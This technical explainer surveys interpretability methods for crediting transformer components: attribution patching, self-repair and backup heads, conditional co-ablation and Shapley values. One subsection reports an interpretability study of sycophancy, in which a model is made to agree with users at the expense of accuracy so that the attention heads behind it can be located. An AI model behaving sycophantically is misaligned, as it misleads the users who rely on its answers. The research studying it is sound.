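The preference for the last writer also appears in newer methods. Anthropic's attribution graphs show how features (learned directions that stand for concepts) influence each other and the output. The original graphs held all attention weights fixed to keep those influences simple to calculate. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes what this left out. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the original graph showed a strong connection from the first "Sally" to the answer. This is correct but unhelpful, because the hard part is finding "Sally" among all the earlier words.

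Kamath and colleagues address this by using the fact that a head's attention score, before conversion to a weight, is a dot product of two vectors, one from each position. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, and the largest pairs indicate why the head attended there. In this case the heads seemed to respond to any name and, separately, to names of aunts and uncles. The researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", but only in its effect on where certain heads attended. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and produced generic names for an aunt. The method restores only part of the credit for steering attention, because it explains why one position scored high but doesn't automatically explain why competing positions scored lower.

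### Estimating many patches at once

Path patching requires separate runs for each pair of sender and receiver. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, counting each head and MLP block as one part, and larger models have far more. Researchers therefore often estimate the results from gradients and patch only the most promising connections.

A gradient measures how fast the score changes when an activation changes very slightly, and a single backward pass through the model computes it for every activation. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, multiplies it by the difference that a patch would make:

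*estimated effect = (activation after the patch − activation before it) × gradient before the patch*

For a vector, this means multiplying entry by entry and adding up the results. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every component. By Nanda's calculation, patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL would take about 30,000 times as much computation.

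*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applies the same idea to connections, in a method called edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP scores every connection and keeps the highest-scoring ones as the circuit. Each score is the change in the sender's output multiplied by the gradient at the receiver's input, which approximates the effect of a path patch between the two.

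The first network from the start of this section shows what can go wrong. With all three heads active, their sum is 14, in the range where the MLP block passes on only a third of any change. The gradient is therefore 1/3, and the estimated loss from removing A is 8 × 1/3, or about 2.7 points. The true loss is 4, because removing A lowers the sum to 6, in the range where the block passes on changes in full. In the corrupted run, the gradient is 1, and the estimates for restoring the heads are 8, 3 and 3, which happen to be exactly right.

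Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) proposed EAP-IG in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. The method averages the gradient over several blends of the two inputs. IG stands for integrated gradients, an older method for crediting the words of an input. The blends lie on a straight line between the inputs' starting vectors, and Hanna and colleagues found that five were enough in practice. Suppose the three heads' outputs grow in proportion along that line. Their sum then goes from 0 to 14. The gradient is 1 for the first 8 units and 1/3 for the last 6, so it averages 10/14. A gets 5.7 points and B and C get 2.1 each, for a total of 10. With only five blends, the total is 8.4 because the bend in this example is so sharp.

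A's score of 5.7 points differs from both the 4 lost by removing it and the 8 gained by restoring it, because the calculation changes all three heads together. Moving only A's output along the line would give exactly 4, but would require a separate calculation for each head. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate that these calculations would take about 25 GPU-days per task on an 8-billion-parameter model.

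*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) presents relevance patching, which keeps attribution patching's three passes but replaces the gradient. An MLP neuron in GPT-2 multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. Relevance patching holds that factor fixed, so it uses the ratio of output to input instead of the slope at one point. It also fixes the amount by which the model rescales the residual stream. In the example, the ratio is 10/14, which gives the same 5.7 and 2.1 as EAP-IG, but only because the corrupted sum is zero. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that relevance patching estimated the effects of real patches better than attribution patching did, mostly for MLP blocks and the residual stream.

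They also list a rule that holds attention weights fixed but didn't use it in their experiments. Under that rule, a head would get no credit for changing another head's queries, as in the original attribution graphs.

A plain gradient can also fail badly in attention. Suppose a head chooses between two words and scores the right one 6 higher. Its weight on that word is 0.9975, and the gradient there is only about 0.0025. A patch that reverses the scores changes their difference by 12 and moves nearly all the weight to the other word. The weight changes by 0.995, but the gradient predicts a change of 12 × 0.0025, or 0.03. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, traced many missed queries and keys to this problem. They fix it by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for what comes afterward.

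Kramár and colleagues found a second problem, which arises when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component's direct effect is 5 and its indirect effect is −4.5, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.05, a tenth of the true value. They reduce the risk of such errors by repeating the calculation with the gradient through one layer at a time set to zero, then averaging the absolute values of the estimates, because the effects are unlikely to cancel in every repetition.

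KL divergence, a common score, can make every estimate zero. It measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones, so it is zero before any patch and can't go lower. Its gradient at that point is therefore zero for every component, however important. EAP-IG avoids this because most of its blends lie away from that point. *Beyond Patching* (2026) and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still present EAP-IG as the standard remedy for flat gradients.

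Attribution patching can misestimate the effects of components early in a long chain even when none of these problems is obvious. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, not from nonlinearity near the patched component. For example, head 4.11 is a previous-token head at the start of the name circuit, and its influence passes through the induction heads, the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. It ranks 7th by real patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. Correcting for the curvature of the score takes one more backward pass and moves the head up to 12th.

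Even with better estimates, credit can't always be added up across components. Nanda notes that the estimates for the heads in one layer add up to the estimate for the layer, but that the estimates for a head in layer 7 and a head in layer 8 can't be added this way, because the layer 7 head may act through the layer 8 head.

Nanda recommends using attribution patching to narrow down candidates and slower methods to confirm them. Real patches on the highest-ranked components will reveal false positives, but not components that the estimate ranked too low. Kramár and colleagues therefore also patch random groups of the remaining components, which gives a statistical limit on the size of any missed effect.

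## Backup components and self-repair

Even an exact patch can make an important component look unimportant if another component makes up for its loss. In a hypothetical example, head P writes the answer, and head Q, in a later layer, writes nearly the same thing only when P's contribution is missing.

| Active heads | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| P | 10 |
| Q | 9 |
| P and Q | 10 |

Removing head P lowers the score by 1 point, removing head Q doesn't change it, and removing both lowers it by all 10 points. Someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that P barely matters and that Q doesn't matter at all.

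P's direct effect is 10, because its own output supplies the whole score, but its total effect is only 1. The 9-point difference is due to self-repair, the tendency of later components to make up for an ablated one. Q is a backup component, one that does little in the intact model but takes over when another component is removed. In the example with A, B and C, removing B from the intact model lowered the score by 1 point, but removing only Q doesn't lower it at all, so that test wouldn't reveal Q's role.

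### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found this problem by accident. Most kinds of head in their name circuit had several copies, so they removed all three name movers they had found at once to check for others. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated the path patching and picked out the eight heads that now had the largest direct effects.

In the intact model, only four of the eight backup heads behaved much like name movers. Two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favored the first "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup behavior came from dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training and so trains a network to work when parts are missing.

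In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the same behavior in a language model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. The model had 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, and they tested it on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking for the sport that Honus Wagner played. They ablated one whole attention layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it gave on other prompts, and measured the logit of the token that the intact model had ranked highest.

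For most layers and prompts, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect. It should normally be at least as large, since it also includes any damage to later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers barely changed. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit.

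Some of this compensation came from weaker suppression rather than from a replacement component. Late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the top token, and they lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the token was ablated. This effect accounted for more of the compensation when the ablated layer was deeper, and for almost all of it at layer 23.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to distinguish self-repair from erasure. Suppose a component writes 10 units. In the self-repair version, a later part writes nothing when those units are present and 10 when they are missing, so the output is always 10. In the erasure version, the later part always writes the negative of what the component wrote, so the output is always 0. Ablating the component leaves the output unchanged in both versions, even though the component produced the entire output in the first and the later part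 cancelled its contribution in the second. To assign credit, a researcher therefore also has to check what the later parts were writing before the ablation.

### Suppression, rescaling and other causes

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is a well-studied case of erasure. It is one of the two heads that lower the right name's logit in the name task. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that when earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that token's logit. This explained 76.9% of the head's impact. If a researcher ablates the component that was copying the token, the head has nothing to suppress, which offsets part of the ablation's effect. In a narrow task, this explained 39% of the self-repair.

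Suppose a copier head adds 10 points to a score and a suppressor head subtracts 7, leaving 3. Ablating the copier removes its 10 points, but the suppressor also stops subtracting 7, so the score falls by only 3. The usual measure counts this as 7 points of self-repair, although no other head has taken over the copying.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether self-repair also occurs on ordinary text, when only one head is missing. They ablated individual heads in models from several families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, using up to a million tokens per model. They define

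*self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect*

If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the tokens where they mattered most. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Researchers therefore can't correct an ablation result by assuming that a fixed share of every head's effect, such as 70%, gets repaired.

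Rushing and Nanda even found self-repair for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, whose output no later head or MLP block reads. The cause was the rescaling step before the logits, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, and all the remaining contributions grow:

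*change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect*

Here S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation. Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.2 and the head's removal subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The rescaling offsets more than a third of the head's direct effect without any other component changing its output.

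In real models, rescaling offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication. The amount of rescaling also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, the rescaling divisor shrank on 91% of tokens when they inserted an output from other text and on every token when they inserted zeros. They suggest either not using zeros as the replacement or holding the divisor fixed.

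They also traced erasure to individual neurons. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron often offset at least 10% of a head's direct effect. But different neurons did this on different prompts. One head in Pythia-160M had no fixed set of backup neurons, since no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

Layers can erase part of each other's output even when nothing has been ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. When they changed how strongly one layer wrote, the next adjusted its correction roughly in proportion. In such models, ablating a layer probably also removes some of the next layer's correction, which would look like self-repair. They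 didn't find this pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain that model's backup name movers.

The 70%, 39% and 30% come from different models and measurements, so they can't be added up into a full account of self-repair.

They also don't explain why a model would have spare heads at all. Rushing and Nanda discuss a speculative answer, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer reduces the remaining error. If an earlier head has already copied the name, a later head that could copy it has no error left to reduce. Two observations support this. The backup name movers copy names on more general text, and they also began to do so in the name task when given the earlier version of the stream that the name movers normally read. On this view, a backup is an ordinary name mover that comes later. But the hypothesis doesn't seem to apply to all types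 of heads, since previous-token and induction heads showed little sign of self-repair in informal checks.

### Conditional co-ablation

Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing the name movers and looking again. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turn this into a general search method. The researcher supplies a primary set, such as the three name movers, and ablates every other head twice, once in the intact model and once with the primary set already gone. Each head's score is

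*score = size of its effect without the primary set − size of its effect with the primary set*

If P is the primary set, Q's effect grows from 0 to 9 points. In the example with A, B and C, if A is the primary set, B's effect grows from 1 to 3. A head that has the same effect in both conditions scores zero, even if that effect is large.

Gong and colleagues measure these effects by variance rather than logit difference. They calculate how much each token's logit changes, then take the variance of those changes across the vocabulary, weighting each token by its original probability. A change that raises all logits equally therefore counts as zero, and the calculation doesn't require the right answer.

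They prove that scores taken from the intact model can miss a backup completely. In their construction, q is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is absent. Two heads, b and n, each have an activation of 1, and the strength of the answer is

*strength = q + (1 − q) × activation of b*

Head n doesn't appear in the formula, so ablating it has no effect and its gradient is zero. The same is true of b while q is 1, because the strength is then 1 whatever b's activation is. Any score calculated from a head's activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it must therefore rate b and n equally in that case. When q is 0, b supplies the whole answer and n still does nothing.

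A further proof shows that the change in a head's effect equals the sum of its interactions with every combination of primary heads. P and Q have only one interaction, and its size is the joint loss of 10 minus the separate losses of 1 and 0, or 9, which equals the growth in Q's effect. Three primary heads form seven combinations, and the method measures the total of the interactions without testing each combination.

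Gong and colleagues tested the method on the name task, using a single sentence template and replacing outputs with zeros. The average logit difference was 2.57. Removing the three name movers lowered it by only 0.28, although they had directly contributed 2.52. The direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads from −0.77 to 0.39. So the backups supplied slightly less than half of the compensation from heads. Reduced copy suppression may explain part of the rest, since the 133 include the two heads that suppress the right name.

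Removing whole groups gave the same pattern as P and Q:

| Heads removed | Sum of losses when removed one at a time | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| all eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The match isn't perfect, because about half of the logit difference survives even without all eleven heads.

Gong and colleagues tested how well conditional co-ablation finds the backups by using it and other methods to rank the 141 heads outside the primary set. They scored each ranking by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so guessing gives 0.5. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941. The best method that used only the intact model, a version of Kramár and colleagues' improved attribution patching, reached 0.665. Measuring effects only after removing the name movers gave only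 0.758, because that ranking also favors heads that were already important before the removal.

Most of the improvement comes from comparing scores with and without the name movers. When Gong and colleagues took the difference between those scores, the same attribution method reached an AUC of 0.938. Even with an AUC of 0.941, the top eight heads included only four of the eight known backups, and the top twenty included six.

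The benchmark favors the method somewhat, because Wang and colleagues also identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made another list using only the intact model, choosing heads that looked like name movers but contributed little. Three of the five heads they chose were also on the original list, and the AUC was 0.983.

Removing other heads that did similar damage did not reliably expose the same backup heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in lost logit difference, overall change to the output, and depth. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an AUC of about 0.40, which is worse than guessing. Rescaling didn't explain the original result either, because holding the divisors fixed raised the AUC for removing the name movers to 0.983.

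The proof rules out only three kinds of evidence from the intact model, and other kinds worked well here. Ranking heads by how strongly they attended from the final word to the right name gave an AUC of 0.96 without ablation. This ranking requires knowing what a name mover looks like, and researchers often won't know what the relevant heads look like for a less familiar behavior.

Gong and colleagues tested whether the selected heads carry out the repair, because finding the known backups doesn't show that they do. They removed the name movers and held the top eight heads at their normal outputs, so that these heads couldn't respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by another 0.90. It fell by another 0.57 when they held the known backups instead, and by another 0.27 when they held random heads, though the results for random heads varied widely.

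They then tested whether adding the heads to a circuit without backups would make it respond to the loss of the name movers as the full model does. This is one case of completeness, which compares a circuit with the model after the same removals. The gap between the two responses was initially 0.47. Adding the top eight heads reduced it to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for Wang and colleagues' full circuit and 0.50 with random additions. But adding eight heads chosen only for their large effects after the removal reduced it to 0.18, even though just one of them was a known backup. A smaller gap is therefore weak evidence that someone has found the right heads.

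A stricter test removed the name movers along with either the selected heads or the known backups, then compared the results. The logit differences were 0.99 apart on average, compared with 1.24 when random heads replaced the selected ones. Gong and colleagues call this a close match, which seems generous because removing all eleven known heads lowers the logit difference by only 1.30. The output probabilities matched more closely.

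Evidence beyond the name task is weaker, partly because no other task has a documented list of backups. In twelve tests covering four mechanisms, the score was positively correlated with measured repair in eleven, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the researchers removed four induction heads along with ten selected heads. This always did more damage than removing the same four with ten random heads, but the improved attribution patching did about as well on average using only the intact model. Damage is also a poor test of whether a head is a backup, since the selections that hurt the name task most in GPT-2 small were the least like the known backups.

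The method also can't start by itself, since someone has to identify the primary set first.

### Joint ablations in a sycophancy study

Researchers who have no primary set in mind can also ablate heads in pairs to look for groups. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, did this for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They had Gemma-2-9B-it, a Google model, play three characters, who agreed out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. Of the 96 heads they tested, 26 mattered more for the warm character than for the other two, and no head was specific to either of the others.

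Jain and colleagues ablated pairs of heads that mattered to the warm character and compared the disruption, measured by KL divergence, with the sum of the disruptions from ablating each head alone. Ablating heads 22.9 and 22.3 together gave 0.032, against a sum of 0.018, a ratio of 1.74. Jain and colleagues describe these two and head 26.6 as a cooperating group. Ablating heads 22.10 and 22.11 together gave 0.004, against a sum of 0.019, a ratio of about 0.24. Jain and colleagues classify these two and head 18.5 as backups that can substitute for one another.

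The ablations separate two groups, but the case of P and Q suggests that the labels are wrong. If either of two heads can replace the other, removing both should cause a larger loss than the separate losses combined. For P and Q, the joint loss is 10 and the separate losses add up to 1. For the name movers and their backups, the figures are 1.30 and 0.67. For heads 22.10 and 22.11, the joint disruption of 0.004 is instead smaller than the disruption from removing at least one of them alone. Removing the other head as well must therefore have undone some of the damage, as one would expect if the two heads push the output in opposite directions.

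The ratio of 1.74 is also hard to interpret because, for small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. Two heads that push the output equally far in the same direction would give a ratio of 2 even if they did not interact. Repeating the ablations with a logit-based score would show whether the heads in the first group cooperate. Neither group explains much of the behavior, since ablating the ten highest-priority heads together had at most 4.4% of the effect of removing a full layer.

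### Credit for an idle component

McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an output belongs to the layer that had the effect in the intact network or to the circuits that compensate after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda similarly ask whether a head with a large direct effect is "irrelevant or important yet compensated for" if the network fully repairs the damage from ablating it.

The case against crediting Q is that it contributed nothing in the intact run. P wrote all 10 points, so an explanation of that output doesn't need to mention Q. Ablation also puts a model in a state it may never reach in normal use, and Rushing and Nanda warn that some self-repair may be a side effect of this. Rescaling is the clearest example, because it enlarges every remaining contribution, and it would make no sense to call all those components backups.

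The case for including Q is the same as for B and C in the earlier example, because an explanation that mentions only P wrongly predicts that the answer will disappear if P is removed. Gong and colleagues argue for this reason that a causal explanation should describe how responsibility shifts when a part fails. Wang and colleagues also want an explanation to include both of two duplicate circuits when either would be enough, but their reason is that the model uses both, which isn't true of P and Q.

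McGrath and colleagues suggest looking for an answer in Joseph Halpern's work on actual causality. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, applied to heads that are simply on or off, gives P and Q 1/2 each for any pass mark up to 9, because removing either makes the other decisive. Shapley values also give Q a substantial share. But an analysis can also hold Q's output fixed at its actual value, zero. Removing P then lowers the score from 10 to 0, so P gets all the credit. The formal framework therefore doesn't settle the dispute, because the answer depends on whether the analysis lets Q respond when P is removed.

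Real backups usually contribute something even when the main components are intact. The eight in the name task contributed 0.57 to the logit difference before anyone removed the name movers, so they should get some credit even for an ordinary run. The disagreement is about the further 1.11 they added after the removal. That amount doesn't help explain why the intact model answered "Mary", but it matters to anyone planning to delete the name movers.

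## Shapley values and the division of credit

Restoring heads A, B and C one at a time credits them with 14 points in total, and removing them one at a time credits them with 6, although the behavior is worth 10. Each test measures a head in only one setting, with the others either all inactive or all active. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule that uses every setting. It divides a team's winnings among its players, whose contributions may depend on who else is playing. Interpretability researchers treat the components as the players and the score as the winnings.

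### The average over all orders

The Shapley calculation starts with all three heads inactive, activates them one at a time, and credits each head with the resulting change in the score. These credits depend on the order, so the calculation averages each head's credit over all six orders.

| Order of joining | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 3 | 1 |
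| B, C, A | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| C, B, A | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| **Average** | **6** | **2** | **2** |

The averages are the Shapley values. Every row adds up to 10, because the steps always lead from a score of 0 to a score of 10, so the averages add up to 10 too. Game theorists call this property efficiency. (Some interpretability papers call it completeness, a word that circuit researchers also use for a different test.)

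Many orders repeat the same comparison, so the usual formula works with groups instead. For n components, the Shapley value of component i is

*(1/n) × sum over all groups S without i of [score(S and i) − score(S)] / (number of such groups of the same size as S)*

Head A adds 8 to the empty group, 6 to B or C alone, and 4 to B and C together. Its Shapley value is therefore (8 + (6 + 6)/2 + 4)/3 = 6.

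Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, list four axioms, and the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all of them. Under efficiency, the credits add up to the whole effect. Under symmetry, two components that add the same amount to every group get the same credit. A component that adds nothing to any group gets zero. Under additivity, a component's credit for the sum of two scores is the sum of its credits for each.

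Restoring alone and removing alone satisfy every axiom except efficiency. Multiplying the removal losses of 4, 1 and 1 by 10/6 would make them add up to 10, giving about 6.7, 1.7 and 1.7. But the multiplier would differ from sentence to sentence, so the credit for the average score would no longer be the average of the credits. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) gives a practical reason to preserve this property. Hospitals that can't share their test data could each compute credits for the same model and add them up.

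Shapley values depend only on the table of scores. The two networks that produce the table for A, B and C therefore have the same Shapley values of 6, 2 and 2, although A's direct effect is 4 points in one network and 8 in the other.

### Credit for a backup

Head P and its backup Q can join in only two orders. If P joins first, it adds 10 and Q adds nothing. If Q joins first, it adds 9 and P adds 1. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 5.5 for P and 4.5 for Q, so Q gets 45% of the credit even though it writes nothing in the intact model.

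The axioms don't prevent this. The zero-credit rule covers only components that add nothing to any group, and Q adds 9 when P is missing. Symmetry can make the problem worse. If Q could score 10 alone, the two heads would be interchangeable in the table and would have to get 5 points each, even though P would still write the whole answer in every normal run.

Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, argue that an average is the wrong tool for finding redundant parts. Their example is a chain of three input variables, each equal to the one before it plus noise, where only the last directly affects the outcome. Anyone who knows the last variable learns nothing more about the outcome from the other two. Yet the Shapley values divide the 3 units of variation that the variables explain into 1/3 for the first, 5/6 for the second and 11/6 for the third.

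Zheng and Raskutti replace the average with the minimum, so a part gets credit only if it adds something in every setting. That gives P 1 point and Q none. The minimum works less well for the chain in which head S steers head W and W copies the right word. Each head adds 10 when the other is active and nothing when it isn't, so both minimums are zero, although the behavior needs both heads. The method assumes that a part which adds nothing to one group also adds nothing to any larger group, and this chain breaks that assumption. Zheng and Raskutti extend the idea to attention heads and circuits, but acknowledge that the assumption can also fail when there is strong redundancy or reorganization after an ablation, both of which occur in the name circuit.

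Q adds either 0 or 9 points, so 4.5 isn't a good description even of its capacity, meaning what it could add across all the states the network might be in. The usual defense of the 4.5 is that a Shapley value measures this capacity and not what a head did in one run. Zheng and Raskutti accept the average for that purpose.

The average also includes states that a model never reaches in normal use. Each group size gets the same weight, so for a head in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, the comparison with all the other heads active gets only 1/144 of the weight. Comparisons with more than half of the other heads missing get half of the weight.

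Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, favor crediting components for actual use. They compare backups to a standard example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so her throw made no difference if we simply compare the outcomes with and without it. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws.

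They apply this to networks by removing sets of heads while holding some later heads at their normal outputs, so that those heads can't compensate. Since nobody knows which heads to hold, they average over many choices. In the name task, the backup name movers scored 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14 when all other heads could respond. Averaging reversed the order, giving the backups 0.60 and the name movers 1.16. The backups still score well above zero, which makes sense because real backups contribute something even in the intact model.

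The same idea changes the Shapley values for P and Q without changing the formula. If a researcher fixes every active head at its output from the intact run, Q always adds zero, so P gets all 10 points. Both sets of scores satisfy the axioms, so the axioms can't settle the dispute over Q.

Fixing every active head isn't a general solution, because it can remove credit from the heads that do the steering as well as from idle backups. In the chain, S and W get 5 points each if W has to compute its output from what reaches it. But if W is fixed at its output from the intact run, it already carries the right word, so W gets all 10 points and S gets none.

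### Shapley values in large networks

Ghorbani and Zou computed Shapley values for all 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier in which each filter responds to one pattern anywhere in an image. They used classification accuracy as the score and removed a filter by fixing its output at its average over a set of images. Removing the 10 filters with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, removing 20 lowered it to 8%, and removing 30 lowered it to the level of random guessing. Removing 20 randomly chosen filters had no effect.

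Ranking filters by neuron conductance, a gradient-based method, required removing about twice as many to do the same damage. Ghorbani and Zou also looked for filters that mattered to a single class of image, such as zebras. In that test, Shapley values identified more damaging sets of filters than a ranking by the loss from removing each filter alone.

The example of P and Q suggests a reason. Ranking heads by single removals gives Q a score of zero and so leaves the backup in place, while Shapley values give both heads a large share. So crediting capacity is useful for finding a group whose removal destroys a behavior. The experiment doesn't show that the shares are right, or that a filter with twice the Shapley value does twice as much.

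Shapley values can also be negative. Ghorbani and Zou took a network that classifies faces by gender and removed the filters that most hurt its accuracy on a demographically balanced test set. Accuracy on the faces of Black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%, and accuracy on the original test data fell only slightly.

Exact Shapley values are hard to compute because the number of groups doubles with every added component. Researchers therefore average over a random sample of orders. For head A, the gains in the six orders have a standard deviation of about 1.6, so 100 random orders would estimate its value of 6 with a typical error of about 0.16. Halving the error takes four times as many orders.

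Ghorbani and Zou saved time in two ways. They stopped evaluating an order once so many filters were missing that the network had practically stopped working, and treated the remaining contributions as zero. They also stopped sampling a filter once it was clearly inside or outside the top 100. In the face network, the second shortcut reduced the samples needed from around 100,000 per filter to under 10,000 for most filters, and the first saved roughly another factor of ten.

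Even so, large models take a lot of computation. Dixit and colleagues studied Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers that each contain eight blocks called experts. Each layer uses two of its experts for any given token. Sampling 1,000 orderings of the 256 experts took just under nine days on one GPU.

They found one expert in an early layer that contributed far more than the rest on arithmetic, language identification and factual recall. Removing it cut average accuracy, normally 87.8%, by 16%, whereas removing the other seven experts in its layer made little difference. On a separate set of school math problems, where the model normally got about 65% right, removing the 70 experts that had contributed least to arithmetic lowered accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-contributing expert.

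This looks like a case of one dominant component and many partial or redundant ones. Dixit and colleagues point out that individual contributions can't show whether two units overlap, so the 70 experts might each perform a small, separate function, or they might be able to replace one another.

Exact calculation is easy when there are few players. *Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) divides the credit for a single attention head among its query, keys and values. Each of the three comes from either the original or the corrupted prompt, so there are only eight combinations. The paper scores each combination by how far the head's output points in the direction that separates the right answer from the wrong one. In GPT-2 small, the query gets most of the credit for the name movers, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that other heads influence the name movers by changing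 their queries.

For the S-inhibition heads, most of the credit goes to the keys. This result is harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues traced the input to these heads through their values. The results may not conflict, since Saurez and colleagues score a head by how directly its output favors the answer, while S-inhibition heads work mainly by redirecting other heads.

These studies all compute Shapley values, but they define an "absent" component differently. Ghorbani and Zou use an average output, Dixit and colleagues leave the expert out of the computation, and Saurez and colleagues use a corrupted prompt. The choice also affects the total credit, because efficiency only guarantees that the credits add up to the difference between the full network's score and its score with every component absent. If the full network scores 4, the credits add up to 8 when removing every component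 gives a score of −4, but to 4 when averaging every component gives a score of 0.

### Interactions between components

Dixit and colleagues' warning about overlap is easy to illustrate with pairs of identical heads:

| Relation between the heads | Either one alone | Both | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| independent | 5 | 10 | 5 and 5 | 0 |
| each needs the other | 0 | 10 | 5 and 5 | +10 |
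| duplicates | 10 | 10 | 5 and 5 | −10 |

Removing one head would lower the score by 5 points, 10 points or not at all, depending on the pair, yet the Shapley values are the same for every pair. The last column distinguishes the cases by giving the interaction, which is the score of the two heads together minus their individual scores. It is positive when the heads are synergistic and negative when they are redundant.

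In the example with A, B and C, the interaction is 9 − 8 − 3 = −2 for A and B, and the same for A and C. For B and C it is 6 − 3 − 3 = 0. The interaction of a larger group is whatever part of its score the smaller groups within it leave unexplained. For all three heads, the solo scores add up to 14 and the pair interactions subtract 4, which gives their joint score of 10, so the three-way interaction is zero.

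A Shapley value is a component's solo score plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in. A gets 8 − 1 − 1 = 6, and B gets 3 − 1 = 2. For P and Q the interaction is −9, so each loses 4.5 points from its solo score. Q gets credit because the rule splits the overlap equally between the two heads, regardless of which one actually produces the behavior.

*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) uses this form of the rule to save computation. An exact calculation for one layer of 12 heads requires evaluating 4,096 groups, but only 12 of these are single heads and 66 are pairs. Ignoring groups larger than pairs would give the exact result for A, B and C. In general it's an approximation, and its accuracy depends on the interactions it leaves out.

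Bouchaffra's results provide little evidence about credit for a behavior, however, because the scores measure how much the position a head attends to most strongly varies across inputs, not what happens to the model's answer. The paper also seems to contain a sign error. Its general formula gives two heads that carry the same information a negative interaction, but its formula for pairs gives them a positive one. A head that duplicates others therefore gains credit when it should lose some.

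Pairwise interactions can miss a lot even when they are calculated correctly. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) use an example with three inputs, each 0 or 1, and an output that is 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1. Someone who knows only two of the inputs still finds the output equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the inputs have predictive value only when all three are known.

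Some interaction scores assign this effect entirely to the group of three, so they give every pair a score of zero. The Shapley interaction index averages a pair's interaction over the possible states of the other inputs. Here the interaction is 1/2 in size when the third input is known and 0 when it isn't, so the index is 1/4 or −1/4, depending on the output. A reader who sees only the pair scores would conclude either that the inputs don't interact or that they interact weakly in pairs.

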